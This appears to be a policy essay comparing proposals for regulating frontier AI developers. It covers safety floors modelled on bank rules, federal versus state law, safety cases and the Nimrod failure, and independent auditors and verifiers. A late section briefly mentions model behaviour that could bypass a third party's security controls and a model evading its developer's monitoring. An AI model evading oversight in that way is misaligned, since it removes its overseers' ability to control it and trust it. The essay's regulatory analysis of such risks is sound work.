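Regulators are phasing in the output floor. The EU began in January 2025 and plans to reach the full 72.5 per cent in 2030, so it is too early to tell how much the floor narrows the differences between banks. The floor can also overstate the risk of a bank whose loans are unusually safe, as some mortgage lenders complain. A bank that the floor already constrains saves no capital by choosing safer borrowers within a category that the standard method treats as equally risky, so it may prefer the borrowers who pay more interest.

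An AI standard could not simply copy this rule, because regulators have no standard method for calculating a model's danger and so no baseline figure to which they could apply the 72.5 per cent. They could build a rough equivalent by having a supervisor run the same tests on every leading model and assign each model a provisional hazard level. A developer with better evidence could argue for a rating at most one level lower. This would let the developer's knowledge count while limiting the damage from a self-serving estimate.

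The bank comparison may understate how far AI developers would diverge. Banks have long records of loan defaults, while nobody has data on pandemics that AI helped to cause. AI developers also have no supervisor who must approve their methods in advance, though some laws, such as the EU's, let a regulator challenge those methods afterwards.

### When a floor becomes a ceiling

Critics of minimum standards worry that companies will do only what the standards require. If extra safety costs money and rivals aren't paying for it, a company that exceeds the minimum is at a disadvantage.

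This matters most when lawmakers base the minimum on what companies already do. CSIS observes that the more demanding state proposals on AI failed in the United States, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such a floor may still help, because companies' practices differ widely. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that some were far cheaper to break than others. It also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least some developers already use. That standard would require companies with weak safeguards to improve, but the most careful ones could leave theirs unchanged.

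ARI's blueprint is meant to keep the best companies improving their safeguards. If a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator can require it of everyone in the next round. That could reward a company whose safeguard is cheap for it and expensive for its rivals. If the safeguard is expensive for everyone, a company may prefer not to show the regulator that it works.

A federal minimum can also become a legal ceiling if it overrides stricter state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but that their draft would override state AI laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law has to replace state rules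 because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Under state rules, a developer that sells the same model everywhere would have to follow several reporting systems, but it could usually meet every state's safeguard requirements by following the strictest, unless two states' requirements were incompatible.

ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders that same month for a strong federal floor that left states free to go further. Under ARI's own blueprint, following the federal rule would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Article 53 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly provides that nothing in the Convention limits the rights people have under national law, so a state can give them more protection.

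By December the American debate had moved towards the groups' position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills before Congress and notes that none of them overrides stronger state laws.

### Reasons that someone can check

Having to explain its decisions can limit a company's freedom, even if the company still makes all of them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must describe and justify in their frameworks how they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model they place on the market, in which they justify accepting the model's risks, describe their safety margins and state the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

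In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, that requirement would make a company that relied on a model's lack of autonomy identify the evidence that would change its conclusion. The company would also find it harder to use a different argument for its next model without explaining the change. But most of this explanation goes to the AI Office. The Code requires companies to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, so outside critics may not see the full argument.

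Written reasons can also be empty. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU Code, that any company may copy. METR describes an unacceptable tier as "a level of risk at which the risk would be unacceptable" without adequate safeguards, which is close to circular. It also lists what a company should consider, such as test results and the scale and probability of harm. METR doesn't present the text as the state of the art or as its own recommendation, but a company could adopt such wording almost unchanged and appear to have explained itself.

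A safety case requires more from the developer, who starts with a claim such as "releasing this model will not make a severe cyberattack much more likely" and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an example. The developer identifies ways attackers could use the model to cause serious harm, designs tasks that stand in for the difficult steps of each attack, and tests the model on them under suitable conditions. If the model fails, the developer cites this as evidence that it can't provide dangerous help. A critic can challenge any step of the argument, for instance by naming an attack that the developer overlooked or showing that better prompts raise the model's score.

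This argument works only for models that fail the tests. For a model like OpenAI's Astra, which has reached the company's highest level for cyber capability, a safety case has to rest on safeguards instead. The developer must show that its filters, monitoring and security will hold against people trying to defeat them, which is usually harder than showing that a model lacks the capability.

Breaking the argument into steps also shows how doubts add up. Suppose a safety case depends on five independent claims and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. A vague assurance that the model is safe would hide this combined doubt, and so would a review that approved each claim separately.

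Safety cases are common in aviation and the nuclear industry, and they have failed there too. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the task largely as paperwork. BAE Systems, which wrote the safety case, left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open, and QinetiQ, an outside adviser, still signed it off.

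### Who reviews the developer

The Nimrod's safety case had an outside reviewer, but the reviewer didn't do its job. Proposals for outside review of AI developers differ mainly on whether government staff or private bodies should do the reviewing.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and to models still under development. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work this way. The examiners would check whether each model is secure against theft and has safeguards that match its hazard level. This mainly limits a company's freedom to judge its own models and safeguards, because the government would define the hazard levels. But examiners who work alongside the same engineers every day may come to share their assumptions or hope to join the company later. The framework would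 rotate examiners and restrict them from taking jobs at the companies they examine.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that chose to join. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies can usually pay technical staff more than the government can, and change their rules faster. However, they would also compete for developers' business, which gives them a reason to offer lenient standards. The government could withdraw a body's licence, but it would need enough expertise to recognise when standards were too lenient.

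The legal protection is meant to persuade companies to join, but it also weakens their reason to do more than the certifier asks. ARI would instead give developers no immunity for passing a review. It would give private verifiers some protection at first, while government examiners were doing the same checks, and reduce it once the public depended on the verifiers' work.

Congress has considered giving private reviewers a large role. The *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, says the July version of her bill would make each very large developer hire a licensed private body to assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This is adequacy review, which ARI would never delegate. If several licensed bodies can each decide what "acceptable" means, the bill would move some interpretive latitude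 from developers to their reviewers without removing it. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that, as a precaution, the bill calls for a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether the private reviewers are still independent of the AI industry.

Capture is a real danger, and there is good evidence on how to reduce it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the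 factories cut their pollution.

ARI's blueprint has several of the same features. Developers would pay private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. Each developer would eventually have two verifiers for each kind of danger, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, and there would be a further review if their findings differed widely. ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, but this is difficult with so few developers. If only five companies are large enough to need verifiers, a verifier that works equally for all five gets 20 per cent of its income from each. The verifiers' findings would also be harder to check than those of Gujarat's auditors, who measured smoke and waste water and whose readings someone else could repeat. Deciding whether an AI safeguard is adequate takes far more judgement, so an honest disagreement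 can look much like a biased one.

The shortage of qualified reviewers is a more immediate problem. ARI sees no healthy market for independent verification yet and would have the government do all the reviews at first. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, similarly objects that the federal plan OpenAI published in June relies on audits whose methods and assessors do not yet exist. Even so, the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Companies hiring in a hurry from a small pool may end up with auditors who lack the skills or independence to challenge them.

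Reviewers also need to know what is happening inside a company before it releases a model. The changes OpenAI has requested to strengthen California's SB 53 would help. Constantin reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, including behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information. This wording would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt. It would not cover a model that evaded only its own developer's monitoring, although OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of companies' internal security controls. The reported changes would not let anyone reject a threshold in a company's framework.

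In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines tied to global revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). By October the company was privately circulating a federal bill that gave the government a narrower power. To block a model, officials would have to show a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the evaluators who tested models would not need a licence (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

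Other proposals would put the burden of delay on the developer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. ARI would let senior officials halt a model immediately in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI's rule that work stops until the two sides settle the question would matter more in ordinary disputes over safeguards. The rule gives the developer a strong reason to produce its evidence quickly, but it also lets a slow or hostile regulator hold up a safe model without proving it dangerous.
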